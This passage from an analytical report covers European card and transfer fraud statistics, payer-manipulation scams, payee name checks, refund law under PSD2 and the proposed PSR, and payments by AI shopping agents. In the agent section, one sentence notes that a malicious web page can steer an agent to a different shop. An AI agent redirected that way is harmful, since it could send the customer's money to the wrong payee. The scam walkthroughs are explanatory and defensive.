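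The EBA and ECB also break down remote card payments without authentication by the reason for skipping it. In the second half of 2024, the fraud rate was 0.02% for payments to trusted payees, 0.08% for payments the provider had analysed and judged low-risk, 0.11% for small payments, 0.12% for merchant-initiated transactions and 0.16% for payments classed as "other".

Most of these rates are above 0.033%, the rate for all card payments, but that average includes shop payments, so 0.091% is a fairer benchmark. By that standard, the payments that providers judged low-risk were only slightly safer than average. This is disappointing for an exemption that depends on picking out safe payments, although the average includes many payments that customers did authenticate.

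The "other" category made up 26% of remote card payments without authentication, and the two institutions want to investigate whether providers are applying the rules correctly.

### Why card fraud is 17 times higher outside the EEA

In the European data, the card fraud rate was 17 times higher when the payee's provider was outside the EEA than when the payment was domestic. European law can't force a shop in Brazil, for example, to support strong customer authentication, so the gap seems to measure how much authentication reduces fraud.

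French data show why that reading is too simple. The *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) of France's payment security observatory, the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement, gives fraud rates for French cards used in France, elsewhere in the EEA and in the rest of the world. A deputy governor of the Banque de France chairs the observatory.

| Location of the payee | All card transactions | Remote payments | Payments in person |
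|---|---|---|---|
| France | 26 | 72 | 8 |
| Elsewhere in the EEA | 164 | 227 | 18 |
| Outside the EEA | 376 | 622 | 141 |

*Euros of fraud per EUR 100,000 spent with French cards in 2025. The first column of figures includes cash withdrawals.*

The fraud rate on French cards is six times higher for payments in the rest of the EEA than for payments within France. The same authentication rules apply to both, so something other than the law must explain the difference. The EBA and ECB suggest that payment firms in different countries don't cooperate well enough against criminals.

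A better comparison is between payments to foreign payees inside the EEA and payments to those outside it, because both cross a border. On that comparison, the gap falls from a factor of 14 to about 2.3.

Even the figure of 2.3 reflects other differences. Remote payments make up 85% of French card spending outside the EEA but only 23% within France. In-person fraud is also far higher outside the EEA, partly because some terminals still read the magnetic stripe, which is easier to copy than the chip. Dynamic linking does not affect in-person fraud, since it applies only to remote payments.

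In addition, some payments outside the EEA are authenticated, because the UK has its own version of the rules and some shops elsewhere authenticate customers voluntarily. The European figures show higher card fraud outside the EEA even when the customer did authenticate, which suggests that these payments are riskier for other reasons. The lack of a legal requirement probably accounts for some of the factor of 17, but the whole factor should not be attributed to authentication.

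### The routes that thieves still use in France

Fraud on online card payments in France fell to EUR 124 per EUR 100,000 in 2025, half the 2020 rate. The rate varies widely depending on the route a payment takes. Most online card payments that need authentication go through the 3-D Secure protocol, but some reach the card issuer without it.

| Route for French cards | Did the customer authenticate? | 2024 | 2025 |
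|---|---|---|---|
| In person | Sometimes | 11 | 11 |
| Online, all routes | Sometimes | 155 | 124 |
| 3-D Secure | Yes | 92 | 85 |
| 3-D Secure | No | 54 | 52 |
| Outside 3-D Secure | Yes | 76 | 75 |
| Merchant-initiated | Not for each payment | 314 | 222 |
| Other online payments outside 3-D Secure | No | 495 | 486 |
| Telephone and mail orders | No | 271 | 322 |

*Euros of fraud per EUR 100,000 spent.*

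In June 2024, the Observatoire adopted a plan to close the weakest routes. The plan relies mainly on a spending limit for each card at each merchant in any 24-hour period. Once a customer reaches the limit, her bank should refuse further payments that don't follow the plan's recommendations.

The Observatoire lowered the limit for online payments outside 3-D Secure in steps, to EUR 0.01 in January 2026, which amounts to a ban. That limit applies when the merchant's payment provider is in the EEA. During 2026 the plan also covered merchants elsewhere, with limits of EUR 1.01 for countries such as the UK and Switzerland, where 3-D Secure is well established, EUR 100 for Africa and the Middle East, and EUR 500 for Asia, the Americas and Oceania.

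Telephone and mail orders have a limit of EUR 500, which should cover every sector except postal catalogue orders by the end of 2026. French card networks have designed a way to authenticate telephone orders. The customer reads out her card number and then approves the payment, usually in her bank's app. Merchants could start using it in the second half of 2026.

Each merchant-initiated payment should carry a valid reference to the original mandate, so that the bank can trace the payment to the customer's agreement. By the end of 2026, the large French banks are also due to let merchants show more detail when a customer approves a subscription, including the amount, frequency and end date of the payments. If a trial month costs EUR 1 and later months cost EUR 40, the customer could see both amounts on the authentication screen.

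The early results are encouraging but need careful interpretation. The share of online payments that bypassed 3-D Secure, excluding merchant-initiated ones, fell by 22% in 2025. Fraud per euro on these payments barely changed, so most of the benefit there came from moving customers off that route.

The fall in merchant-initiated fraud is harder to interpret. The Observatoire partly attributes it to its work with a few merchants that had especially high fraud, but merchants chosen after a bad year often do better the next year anyway. Some of what banks record as fraud on these payments may also be commercial disputes, where a customer forgets or regrets taking out a subscription and tells her bank that she never agreed to it.

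The fraud rate for telephone and mail orders rose from 271 to 322 even though the value of fraud fell by 7%, to EUR 37.7 million. The rate rose because the total value of these orders fell faster, by 21%. A fraud rate can therefore mislead, since a plan that drives honest customers away from a risky route can raise that route's rate while reducing fraud overall.

### Did authentication cause the fall?

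The EBA (2025) announced that the European report confirmed that strong customer authentication "has contributed to reducing fraud levels". This is probably true of cards, but the European data can't confirm it. Full data start in 2022, after the rules had taken effect, so there is no earlier period to compare them with.

Comparing fraud on authenticated and unauthenticated payments doesn't show how much fraud authentication prevents, because banks choose which payments to authenticate. Suppose a bank handles EUR 100 million of risky payments and EUR 100 million of safe ones. Without authentication, thieves would steal EUR 100,000 from the first group and EUR 10,000 from the second. The bank authenticates only the risky payments and stops 80% of the fraud on them. That leaves EUR 20,000 of fraud on the authenticated payments and EUR 10,000 on the others, so authentication appears to double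 fraud even though it prevented EUR 80,000 of it.

In France, authenticated payments made through 3-D Secure had a fraud rate of 85 per 100,000 in 2025, compared with 52 for 3-D Secure payments without authentication. The Observatoire reasonably concludes that banks are exempting the right payments from authentication.

The EBA and ECB also attribute the high fraud rate on authenticated transfers to banks authenticating the riskier ones. They are less cautious in interpreting the card figures, where the simple comparison favours authentication. If banks also authenticate the riskier card payments, authentication reduces card fraud by more than the factor of two in that comparison.

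But another bias makes authentication look more effective than it is. A thief with a stolen card number will look for a shop that doesn't ask for authentication. If authentication stops him at one shop and he steals the same sum at another, the gap in fraud between authenticated and unauthenticated payments widens, but total fraud stays the same. The European report finds signs of this, including many small card frauds that may be attempts to stay below the amount at which banks check.

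The French figures go back to 2020, when many online shops had not yet adopted the new checks. The fraud rate on online card payments has halved since then, but the total value of fraud on French cards, including withdrawals, hardly changed, from EUR 473 million in 2020 to EUR 475 million in 2025. Card use grew by 45% over the same period, from EUR 694 billion to EUR 1,005 billion, so fraud would probably have grown too without better security.

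Other defences also improved during those years. French banks, for example, have been adding artificial intelligence to their fraud detection systems. A bank may adopt a new risk model and a new authentication app in the same year, so a fall in its fraud rate can't be credited to either one alone.

National differences suggest that these other factors matter a lot. Every EEA country has essentially the same authentication rules, but in 2024 the card fraud rate ranged from 0.013% in Poland to 0.057% in France. Shopping habits, the share of foreign purchases and the quality of reporting may all contribute to the differences.

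Payments by phone in French shops are a cleaner test. The Observatoire and the EBA had reminded banks to use strong customer authentication whenever somebody adds a card to a phone wallet, and banks now do so systematically. The fraud rate on these payments fell from 16 to 9 per 100,000 in 2025, while the rate for all in-person card payments stayed at 11. Growth in phone payments can't fully explain the drop. They grew by 38%, which would lower the rate if the new users were honest, but the value of the fraud also fell by about EUR 2 million.

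The evidence suggests that strong customer authentication reduced card fraud, though by an unknown amount. The strongest reason to believe this is that a thief who has only the card number can't provide the customer's fingerprint or unlock her phone, so a bank that requires these checks will usually stop him. Theft of card details accounted for 56% of remote card fraud by value in 2024.

### Why the benefit is unclear for credit transfers

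Unlike a card payment, a bank transfer can't be made with just the number printed on a card. A thief has to get into the customer's online bank or persuade her to send the payment. Authentication helps against the first method but does little against the second, because the customer passes the check herself with her phone and PIN.

The second method, manipulating the payer, grew from 57% of the value of credit transfer fraud in the first half of 2022 to 76% in the second half of 2024. For card fraud, its share in the second half of 2024 was 9%. Authentication may well have contributed to the shift toward manipulation by making it harder to steal without the customer's help. If so, the shift is partly a sign that the checks work.

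The types of transfer that banks exempt also distort the comparison. Many are company payments through secure corporate systems, which had a fraud rate of only about 0.0001%. By the EBA and ECB's figures, transfers between a customer's own accounts had a rate of about 0.002% in 2024, above the average for all transfers, although both institutions describe them as an unlikely target. Transfers to trusted payees had an even higher rate, about 0.004%. The company payments are therefore probably the main reason exempt transfers look safe.

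Large payments by companies also make transfers as a whole look much safer than cards. The average credit transfer in the EEA was EUR 5,370 in 2024, and a few very large payments can add a great deal to the total value transferred without adding any fraud. In France, instant transfers, which mostly come from consumers, had a fraud rate of 41 per 100,000 in 2025, close to the rate of 47 for cards and about 27 times the rate for French transfers overall.

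### How large is payer manipulation?

The Observatoire puts fraud by payer manipulation in France at EUR 516 million in 2025, up 34% from 2024. That was just over 40% of all payment fraud, compared with 21.6% in 2021.

However, the Observatoire doesn't count manipulated customers. It uses a proxy, adding together two kinds of fraud that are likely to involve manipulation:

- fraudulent card payments that passed strong customer authentication (EUR 140 million);
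- fraudulent transfers made through online banking (EUR 376 million).

The proxy counts a fraudulent payment that passed a strong check as manipulation, because somebody probably tricked the customer into approving it. This is often true, but a thief who takes over a customer's phone number can receive her codes himself, and one who registers his own phone in her name can approve payments without speaking to her. The proxy also counts all online-banking fraud as manipulation, even where the bank used an exemption and the customer approved nothing.

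The proxy leaves out customers who are tricked into ordering a transfer by telephone or letter. The Observatoire also doesn't treat fake investments, romance scams or false online sales as payment fraud, even though the victims send money because somebody lied to them. The French interior ministry does count these, but it counts victims who go to the police, so its figures can't simply be added to the Observatoire's.

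The EUR 516 million figure is therefore most useful for tracking a trend. Almost all of the recent growth came from online banking, where fraud rose by 54% in 2025 while the value of transfers rose by 18%. Fraud on authenticated card payments stayed at EUR 140 million. The European data, in which providers classify each fraud by type, show the same shift towards manipulation, which makes the French trend more believable.

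### What would isolate dynamic linking

None of these figures separates the effect of dynamic linking from that of the rest of strong customer authentication. If a thief uses a stolen card number and the bank asks for a fingerprint, the payment fails because his fingerprint doesn't match. It would also fail if the authentication code weren't tied to the amount and payee.

In the European data, the category closest to the fraud that dynamic linking is meant to prevent is the modification of a genuine payment order, as when malware changes a EUR 50 payment to a friend into a EUR 5,000 payment to a thief. This category made up only 1% to 2% of credit transfer fraud by value between 2022 and 2024. Dynamic linking may have made this fraud rare, or the fraud may always have been rare. Comparable figures from before September 2019 would help to show which is true, but full European reporting began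 too late to provide them.

Linked and unlinked codes are also difficult to compare in the EEA today, because every code for an online payment should now be linked. However, some banks replaced ordinary one-time codes with linked ones earlier than others. If the banks still have their fraud records from that time, researchers could check whether modified orders fell at each bank when it switched, and whether other fraud, which linking shouldn't affect, stayed the same.

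Banks could also count how often a code is refused because the amount or payee has changed. Investigators could sample these refusals from the transaction logs to find out how many came from attacks and how many from harmless changes, such as a shop adding a delivery charge. Banks could separately record when customers decline a payment because they don't recognise the details on their screen, which would measure the part of dynamic linking that depends on customers reading those details.

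A bank could run an experiment to measure the effect of authentication as a whole. Exemptions are optional, so it could authenticate a random selection of exempt payments and compare their fraud rate with that of the rest. Random selection would remove the bias that comes from authenticating the riskiest payments. A simpler method would compare payments just below and just above EUR 30, the limit for exempting small online payments, but thieves also know the limit and can keep their payments below it.

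Banks can't lawfully switch off dynamic linking for an experiment, but they can vary how they show the payment. One group of customers might see the payee's verified name in large letters, while another sees the current screen. If fewer customers in the first group approved fraudulent payments, the difference would be due to the display, since both groups' codes would be linked in the same way.

Counts of refused codes would still understate the benefit. A thief who knows that changing the payee will invalidate the code has no reason to try, and the bank's logs don't record attacks that nobody attempts.

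## Handling approvals obtained by deception

Dynamic linking ensures that the money goes to the account the customer approved, but not that the account belongs to the person she means to pay, or even that she knows she is making a payment. Fraudsters exploit this gap through payer manipulation, which now causes most credit transfer fraud in Europe.

### Two approvals that pass every check

A customer types her online banking password into a fake website. The next day a fraudster phones her, with the caller ID falsified to show her bank's number. He logs in with her password and orders a payment of EUR 4,000 to a Paul Martin. If the bank asks her to approve the login, he tells her it is an identity check. He then says that a criminal is trying to make the payment and that she must cancel it in her banking app. The app shows her the payment, and she approves it with her fingerprint, believing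 that she is cancelling it.

This example is invented, but it follows the method that the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement describes for false bank adviser fraud, the most frequent form of payer manipulation in France.

In another common scam, a homeowner owes her builder EUR 12,000. A thief who has broken into the builder's email sends her the invoice with his own account number (IBAN) in place of the builder's. She enters the builder's name, the IBAN and the amount, compares her phone's screen with the invoice, and approves the payment. She learns of the theft three weeks later, when the builder asks for his money.

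| Requirement | False bank adviser | Changed invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent elements | Her own phone and fingerprint | Her own phone and fingerprint |
| Awareness of amount and payee | The app shows EUR 4,000 and Paul Martin | The app shows EUR 12,000, the IBAN and the name she typed |
| Code specific to both | It depends on EUR 4,000 and Martin's account | It depends on EUR 12,000 and the thief's account |
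| Code matches the order | Yes | Yes |
| Any change invalidates the code | Nobody changes the order | The thief changed the IBAN before she placed the order |
| What she wrongly believes | That her fingerprint cancels the payment | That the account is the builder's |

Reading the screen carefully would not have protected the customer or the homeowner. The caller had already told the customer the amount and the name, so a correct display made his story more convincing. The homeowner checked the screen against a document the thief had written, so the details matched.

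Thieves also use the invoice method against companies, along with "president fraud", in which someone posing as a senior executive demands an urgent and confidential transfer. French judicial police learned of 640 such cases against companies and public bodies in 2025, with losses of EUR 43 million, an average of about EUR 67,000 per case.

### Contradicting the caller

The simplest defence is to show customers what they are approving, so they can see when it differs from what a thief has told them. The Observatoire asks banks to state the amount and payee at each step of authentication, and to say whether the payment is single or recurring and that approval is irrevocable. Banks should also offer a clear way to refuse. A customer who reads "You are sending EUR 4,000 to Paul Martin" above buttons marked "Send" and "Refuse" has some reason to doubt a caller who tells her that "Send" will cancel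 the payment.

Customers can also learn a simple rule in advance. A bank never needs its customer to do anything to stop a suspect payment, according to the Banque de France's *À l’occasion de son dixième anniversaire, l’Observatoire salue la maîtrise globale* (2026). Anyone who phones and asks for an approval to stop a fraud is therefore lying.

Neither measure helps much once the caller has frightened her. He can tell her the wording is standard. The Observatoire also warns that manipulated customers are less receptive to messages from their bank. It concludes that banks must protect customers in spite of themselves, which means using defences that don't depend on what the customer believes.

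### Comparing the name with the account

Until recently, banks often sent a transfer to the IBAN the customer entered without checking whether the payee's name matched the account holder's. Under Article 88 of PSD2, a bank that follows the IBAN on the order has executed the payment correctly, even if the account belongs to someone other than the named payee.

Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to verify the payee before a customer approves a euro transfer. The customer's bank sends the name and IBAN to the payee's bank, which compares the name with the account holder's. The customer then sees whether the names match and, if they nearly match, the account holder's actual name. She can still approve the transfer after a warning.

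This check works best against the changed invoice. The homeowner types the builder's name, but the account belongs to a stranger, so she gets a warning before any money leaves. The thief can change the name too, though. His invoice might ask her to pay a finance company that has supposedly bought the debts owed to the builder, and if he controls an account in that company's name, she will see a match. Companies may also opt out of the check when they send many payments in one file, and it may not be available for transfers outside Europe or in other currencies.

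The check is much less effective against the false adviser, because he places the order himself. He types Paul Martin's name correctly, and any warning would appear on his own screen. If he instead persuades the customer to move her savings to a "safe account" supposedly in her own name, she will see that the names don't match. He then has to explain the mismatch, perhaps by telling her that the account is too new to appear in the bank's records.

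Nobody can yet tell from the French fraud figures how well the check works. Fraud through online banking rose by 54% in 2025, but the check was in force for less than three months of that year. Comparing the two scams in 2026 would be more informative. If the check works, changed-invoice fraud should fall relative to false-adviser fraud, which the check hardly affects.

The PSR would give banks a financial reason to run the check properly. Under recital 78 of the Council of the EU's text, the payer's bank must refund the whole transfer if a missing or incorrect check caused the loss. It can recover the money from the payee's bank if that bank was at fault.

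### Monitoring the payment

The technical standards have required banks to monitor transactions since 2019. Monitoring can reveal that a customer has been deceived because it examines her behaviour and the characteristics of the payment. The Observatoire recommends watching for suspicious sequences, such as a customer closing a savings account, adding a new payee, raising her transfer limit and then ordering an unusually large transfer. It also suggests that banks consider using data from the customer's phone to detect whether she is on a call while approving an unusual payment.

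For card payments, *The monitoring you have to prove* (Berryman, 2026) suggests assessing the customer's behaviour again after authentication but before the payment goes through. The bank might notice that she approved much faster than usual, or that she had an incoming call at the time. Berryman points out that neither signal proves fraud, since people answer the phone while shopping.

The changed invoice is harder to spot from the payer's side, because a homeowner sending EUR 12,000 to a new payee looks like someone paying for building work. Arnal (2026) explains in *Sharing Fraud Intelligence Under the Payment Services Regulation* that the thief's bank may be better placed to notice, because it can see unusual sums arrive and leave again within minutes. The PSR would require the payer's bank to monitor payments before it sends the money, and the payee's bank to monitor them before it makes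 the money available. Thieves in France increasingly collect money in French accounts, and the fraud rate on domestic transfers rose by about 45% in 2025, so French banks often receive the stolen money as well.

Scams are rare among transfers, so even an accurate system will stop many legitimate ones. Suppose a bank handles a million transfers, of which 50 are scams. Its system stops 40 of the scams and 0.1% of the legitimate transfers, or about 1,000. This means 96% of the transfers it stops are legitimate.

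### Delaying or refusing it

Most stopped payments are legitimate, so the bank usually needs to question the payer before it refuses one. Under recital 86d of the Council of the EU's text, the bank should contact the payer, explain the risk it has identified and ask for the information it needs. In the invoice scam, the bank could ask the homeowner whether she has confirmed the new IBAN by calling the builder on a number she already had. If she hasn't, she will probably make that call, which can expose the scam at once.

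The same conversation may not work against the false adviser, who can stay on the line and tell the victim what to answer. A delay helps more if it lasts longer than the call and gives the victim time to talk to someone else.

Banks have little time, however. An ordinary transfer must generally arrive by the end of the next business day, and an instant transfer in euros within ten seconds. The Council's text therefore drops the duty to contact the payer for instant transfers and leaves the bank to decide based on its monitoring and any other information it has. Instant transfers made up 17% of French transfers by number in 2025. Their fraud rate fell from about EUR 46 to EUR 41 per EUR 100,000, but their value more than doubled in a year, so the amount stolen still rose by EUR 98 million.

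A low limit on instant transfers, set for each customer, is a useful fallback because it caps the loss even if the customer has been deceived. A sudden request to raise it is a warning sign because thieves know the limit restricts how much they can take.

The Council also protects customers from overcautious banks. A bank may not treat a payment as suspicious merely because it is unusual, or refuse a payment solely because a name check failed. A bank that refuses a payment must give its reasons and tell the customer how to challenge the decision. If it refuses because it suspects fraud, it may not charge the customer a fee.

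### Sharing what each bank knows

Banks can block payments to an account that a thief has used to defraud another bank's customer if they know about it. French banks have been able to share this information through a national file of suspect accounts since May 2026. The PSR would require payment providers across the EU to join information-sharing arrangements and exchange data when they have objective reasons to suspect a user of fraud.

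The file cannot protect the first victim of each account, so a thief with a supply of new accounts can keep defrauding people. Arnal sees further problems with the EU rules. They don't set a common data format or threshold for suspicion, so national and private schemes may be unable to exchange alerts. They also fix the categories of data that providers may share, which could exclude the signals needed to detect the next type of scam.

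Some of this rigidity protects innocent people. Providers may not share a profile of how a customer normally uses her credentials. They must also assess another provider's report themselves before closing an account because of it, since one bank's mistake could otherwise shut someone out of every bank.

Many scams begin where banks can't see them, with an advertisement, a fake website or a phone call. A social network may not know that an advertisement leads to fraudulent payments until a bank tells it. The PSR would require telecoms companies and very large online platforms to set up communication channels with payment providers, but the duty to share data through them would be weaker than the duty to share it between banks.

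French telecoms companies have already made it harder to falsify phone numbers and the sender names on text messages. According to the Banque de France, this forces fraudsters to use ordinary mobile numbers, which are easier to identify. It is one of the few defences with an observed effect, but that effect is a change in fraudsters' methods, and the total they stole by manipulation still rose in 2025.

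### Who bears the loss under PSD2

PSD2 entitles fraud victims to a refund if they did not authorise the payment or if the provider executed it incorrectly. It does not entitle customers to a refund if they authorised a payment because an impersonator deceived them, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *Combatting payment account fraud* explains.

The homeowner agreed to send EUR 12,000 to that IBAN, and her bank did what she asked. Unless the bank failed to run the name check properly, she will probably bear the loss and still owe the builder.

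The customer who spoke to the false adviser has a better argument. She touched the sensor to cancel a payment, so she can say that she never consented to make one. Her bank will point to its log of a successful authentication, linked to EUR 4,000 and Paul Martin's account. The log is evidence of what she approved, but it doesn't settle the dispute, which is about what she thought her approval would do.

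Under PSD2, a record of a payment instrument's use is not conclusive. Recital 76a of the Council of the EU's text applies the same caution to strong customer authentication, in disputes over gross negligence as well as authorisation. In France, the Observatoire already asks banks to look at more than the log. Within one business day of a complaint, the bank should consider which device and location the order came from, how recently the device that approved it was enrolled, what the screen displayed, and how the customer says the thief manipulated her. If the bank doubts that she consented, it should refund her.

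Customers nevertheless bore about 85% of the EUR 2.2 billion lost to credit transfer fraud in the European Economic Area in 2024. The EBA attributes this mainly to scams.

### Recent rulings on refunds

A customer who did not authorise a payment can still lose her refund if she was grossly negligent, and banks have often relied on this. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026) concerned a woman in Poland who was selling something online. A supposed buyer told her to confirm the sale through a link, which led to a copy of her bank's website. She entered her login details, and the thief used them to transfer about EUR 700. She reported the transfer to her bank the next day, but it refused to refund her because it considered her grossly negligent.

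On 15 October 2026 the court ruled that the bank must refund the customer before it can dispute her liability. It must do so by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect her of fraud and reports them to the national authority, which is the only exception. The bank can then try to recover the money from her, but it must prove that she was grossly negligent. The court reasoned that otherwise the victim would have to bear the cost and trouble of going to court to get her money back.

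The ruling should change what many banks do. Many Belgian banks refused to refund customers until they had examined the customers' conduct, according to The Brussels Times' *EU court says banks must refund phishing victims before proving negligence* (2026). The Observatoire's 2023 recommendations also let a French bank withhold the refund if it has enough evidence of gross negligence. That part now looks incompatible with PSD2.

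Customers also have to report unauthorised payments quickly. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-665/23* (2025) concerned a man with a gold deposit account at Veracash, a French firm. Veracash sent him a new card in March 2017, and daily withdrawals followed until May. The court held that a card user who knows about an unauthorised payment and delays reporting it, deliberately or through gross negligence, loses the refund, even if he reports it within the outer limit of 13 months. The court was interpreting the first Payment Services Directive, which still applied in 2017, but PSD2 has the same limit.

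Neither ruling settles what gross negligence is. Belgium's Supreme Court gave a definition for Belgian law in June 2026, and Deloitte Legal's *Courts impose enhanced accountability on payment service providers for phishing related fraud* stresses that courts must assess negligence in context. The Council's text similarly lists circumstances to consider, including how new and complex the fraud was, whether the bank gave a clear and specific warning, and whether the customer ignored it. Its example of gross negligence is keeping a PIN or password beside the card, where anyone can read it.

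### What the PSR would change

The PSR would entitle a consumer to a refund when a thief impersonates her bank, even if she authorised the payment. The thief must have misused the bank's name and channels, such as its phone number, email address, website or app. She must report the fraud to the bank and the police without undue delay, and she would lose the refund if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

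The customer in the first example would qualify because the call seemed to come from her bank's number. She would not qualify if the thief had claimed to be from the police or the tax office. The European Parliament wanted to cover impersonation of any relevant public or private body, according to Better Regulation's *Article 59 Impersonation fraud* (2024), but the agreed text is narrower.

Because this refund right focuses on the bank's channels, on a strict reading it would not cover victims of thieves who call from ordinary mobile phones and claim to be from the bank, although the lie and the loss are the same as when thieves falsify the bank's number. Thieves will make more of these calls as telecoms companies stop them from falsifying bank numbers.

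The PSR would also create a refund that applies whoever the thief pretended to be. Under Article 83(1a), the payer's bank would have to refund a disputed payment unless it gave her evidence that both banks had monitored the payment. Without that evidence, the bank could refuse only if she had committed fraud herself. As Berryman points out, the refund applies whether or not she authorised the payment, so the homeowner could claim it too. He also notes that the text doesn't specify how one bank would prove what the other did.

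This rule is useful, but it rewards banks for keeping records as well as for detecting fraud. A bank whose system examined the EUR 12,000 payment, found nothing wrong and saved the result could show that its monitoring ran. It could still be liable for poor monitoring, depending on how strictly supervisors and courts interpret the duty.

The PSR would undo some of what customers won in October on unauthorised payments. If a bank has objective reasons to suspect gross negligence or fraud, recital 77 allows it up to 15 business days to investigate before it refunds the customer or refuses. Under that rule, the woman in Poland might have waited three weeks for an answer, but the bank would have had to invite her to give her version of events before concluding that she was at fault.

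The UK has gone further by requiring banks, since October 2024, to reimburse most victims who were tricked into sending a transfer within the country, whoever the thief pretended to be. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, and reimbursement was initially capped at GBP 85,000 per claim. The rules cover consumers, charities and very small firms. Banks can refuse to reimburse customers who were grossly negligent, unless those customers are vulnerable.

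| | PSD2 | PSR text | UK rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| False bank adviser | Refund if she did not authorise the payment | Refund if the thief misused her bank's channels | Refund |
| Changed invoice | Usually no refund | Refund only if the name check failed or the bank cannot show monitoring | Refund |

*Assuming a consumer who reports promptly and was not grossly negligent.*

### Should the provider pay?

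The main argument for making banks bear these losses is that they can do more than their customers to prevent them. Suppose a bank's system flags a group of EUR 4,000 transfers, 1% of which are scams. The expected loss is EUR 40 per transfer, and a phone call to the customer costs EUR 10. Customers bore roughly 85% of the losses in 2024. If the bank bears only the other 15%, a call saves it at most EUR 6 and isn't worth making. If the bank bears the whole loss, calling is worthwhile if it stops more than a quarter of the scams.

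The UK splits the cost of reimbursing the victim between the victim's bank and the thief's bank, which gives the thief's bank a reason to act as well. Under PSD2, that bank loses little when another bank's customer is scammed, even though it opened the account that received the money.

The Council of the EU argues against refunding every deceived customer because it would be very expensive for providers and might make customers less careful. The second reason seems weak in the case of the false adviser, because the victim thinks she is protecting her money and isn't relying on a refund when she takes the risk. It is stronger in the invoice case, where a homeowner who expects a refund might not bother to phone the builder. A general refund right would also attract false claims of deception.

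Blocked payments are probably the greater danger. Refusing every transfer in the EUR 4,000 group would save the bank an average of EUR 40 per transfer, and most of the harm would fall on the 99% of customers who were honest. One of them might lose a flat because her deposit arrived late. The PSR's refunds therefore need to be accompanied by its limits on refusal, and a supervisor should track how many honest payments banks stop as closely as how much fraud they miss.

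Liability also encourages only those who bear it to prevent fraud. Arnal notes that the PSR makes a bank refund the victim of an impersonation scam but gives her no equivalent claim against the platform or telecoms company that carried the thief's message. The bank can warn her, delay the payment or refuse it, but it can't take down the fake website where the thief got her password.

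## Applying the rules to purchases by AI agents

Suppose a customer tells an AI agent, "Buy these shoes if they drop below EUR 90." At 3 a.m., a shop cuts the price to EUR 84, including delivery. The agent notices within a minute, but the customer is asleep, and her bank may require her fingerprint to approve the payment.

According to *Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the EU has no special regime for payments by agents, so PSD2 and its technical standards apply. There are three main ways to buy the shoes: the customer can approve the final basket herself, her bank can apply an exemption, or she can give the shop a standing mandate to charge her card.

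*Trust Me, I’m an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that Visa announced live transactions by AI agents across Europe in July 2026, with more than 30 card issuers and merchants, and that Mastercard says all its European issuers can now take part in its own scheme.

### Why the agent cannot authenticate for her

The elements of strong customer authentication have to belong to the payer. Once she has given her PIN to an agent, it is no longer something only she knows. The agent cannot supply her fingerprint, because that is part of her body. The agent can hold its own cryptographic key, but that key identifies the agent, and the bank needs evidence that the payer took part.

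The law firm Taylor Wessing sees the same difficulty because every authentication method is closely tied to a person. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) says that no current UK or EU rule explicitly covers authentication initiated by anything other than a human.

The customer could also lose her refund if she lends the agent her credentials. PSD2 requires her to take all reasonable steps to keep them safe, and contracts with card issuers usually forbid sharing them, as Ashurst's *AI Powered Payment Agents* points out. If a thief got her password from the agent, her bank could argue that she had been grossly negligent.

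Freshfields suggests that the agent could instead carry a token, a digital pass limited in time and scope, which shows that the customer authenticated earlier, so the agent never handles her PIN. But for an online payment, the authentication must also be specific to an amount and a payee, and a token for "shoes below EUR 90" does not specify a payee. The token therefore helps only if she knew which shop she was paying when she authenticated.

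Under recital 118 of the Council of the EU's text, the PSR would require strong customer authentication when a customer remotely creates a token that stands in for her card. That check confirms that the card is hers, but it doesn't approve any particular purchase made with the token.

### Approving the final basket

In the simplest arrangement, the agent fills the basket and waits for the customer to approve the payment. The bank's app shows her the amount, for example EUR 84, and the shop's name. She approves with her fingerprint, and the authentication code is specific to that amount and that shop. The agent has done the work she would otherwise have done in a browser, and the existing rules apply unchanged. If a malicious web page has steered the agent to another shop, she has a chance to notice the wrong name before she approves.

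The drawback is that she has to be awake. By 7 a.m. the shoes may have sold out or gone back to EUR 110.

If she has chosen the shop, she might be able to approve the purchase on Monday without having to approve the payment again later. By the logic of the EBA's answers on hotel bookings and grocery orders, she could authenticate a maximum of EUR 89.99 to this shop, and the payment of EUR 84 on Thursday would be valid. However, in those cases the customer had already agreed to buy something, so it is uncertain whether the answers extend to a purchase that may never happen.

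This approach also fails if she lets the agent search twenty shops for the best price, because on Monday she has no specific payee to approve.

### Relying on an exemption

The shoes cost EUR 84, which is above the EUR 30 limit of the exemption for small online payments. Many agent purchases will also exceed that limit. Meta reported that purchases through its Muse agent averaged more than USD 200, according to Birch.

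The exemption for low-risk payments is more promising, because a bank with a low enough fraud rate can use it for card payments of up to EUR 100. But the bank must find nothing abnormal about the payment, and an agent's behaviour may well look abnormal. Freshfields notes that many fraud systems raise an alert when someone makes many payment requests in quick succession, which agents can do for good reasons. It suggests that banks develop analytics that consider the user's original instruction and the agent's identity and past transactions.

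Ashurst thinks some agent purchases could use the exemption for trusted payees. If the customer has put the shop on her bank's list, the bank can let the payment through at 3 a.m. But the exemption has no maximum amount, and her EUR 90 limit exists only in her conversation with the agent, so the list wouldn't stop the agent from buying ten pairs or a EUR 600 coat.

An agent can't count on any exemption, so it needs some way to reach the customer when the bank asks for authentication after all.

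### A standing mandate to the shop

The customer could leave the agent out of the payment. She authenticates once and gives the shop a mandate to charge her card if the price falls below EUR 90. The shop tracks its own price and charges her EUR 84 on Thursday. This is a merchant-initiated transaction, like a gym's monthly charge, so she doesn't have to authenticate again.

However, the shop has to offer such a mandate, and she would need a separate one for each shop. As with the gym, her bank may not know about the limit she agreed to.

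For bank transfers, the PSR would allow an arrangement in which the bank knows the terms. Under recital 109a of the Council's text, the customer and the payee agree how often she will pay and how much. She then authenticates an instruction to her bank to pay the payee's requests on those terms, and the amounts can vary. The bank can therefore check the requests against the agreed terms. The recital is about recurring transfers, so it would suit an agent that reorders groceries every week better than one that buys a single pair of shoes.

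| | She approves the basket | The shop is a trusted payee | The shop has a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Fixed at EUR 84 | No limit in the exemption | Limited by her terms with the shop |
| Payee | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Who starts the payment | The customer | The agent, for the customer | The shop |
| Possible while she sleeps | No | Yes, if the bank applies the exemption | Yes |

### Is an agent's purchase merchant-initiated?

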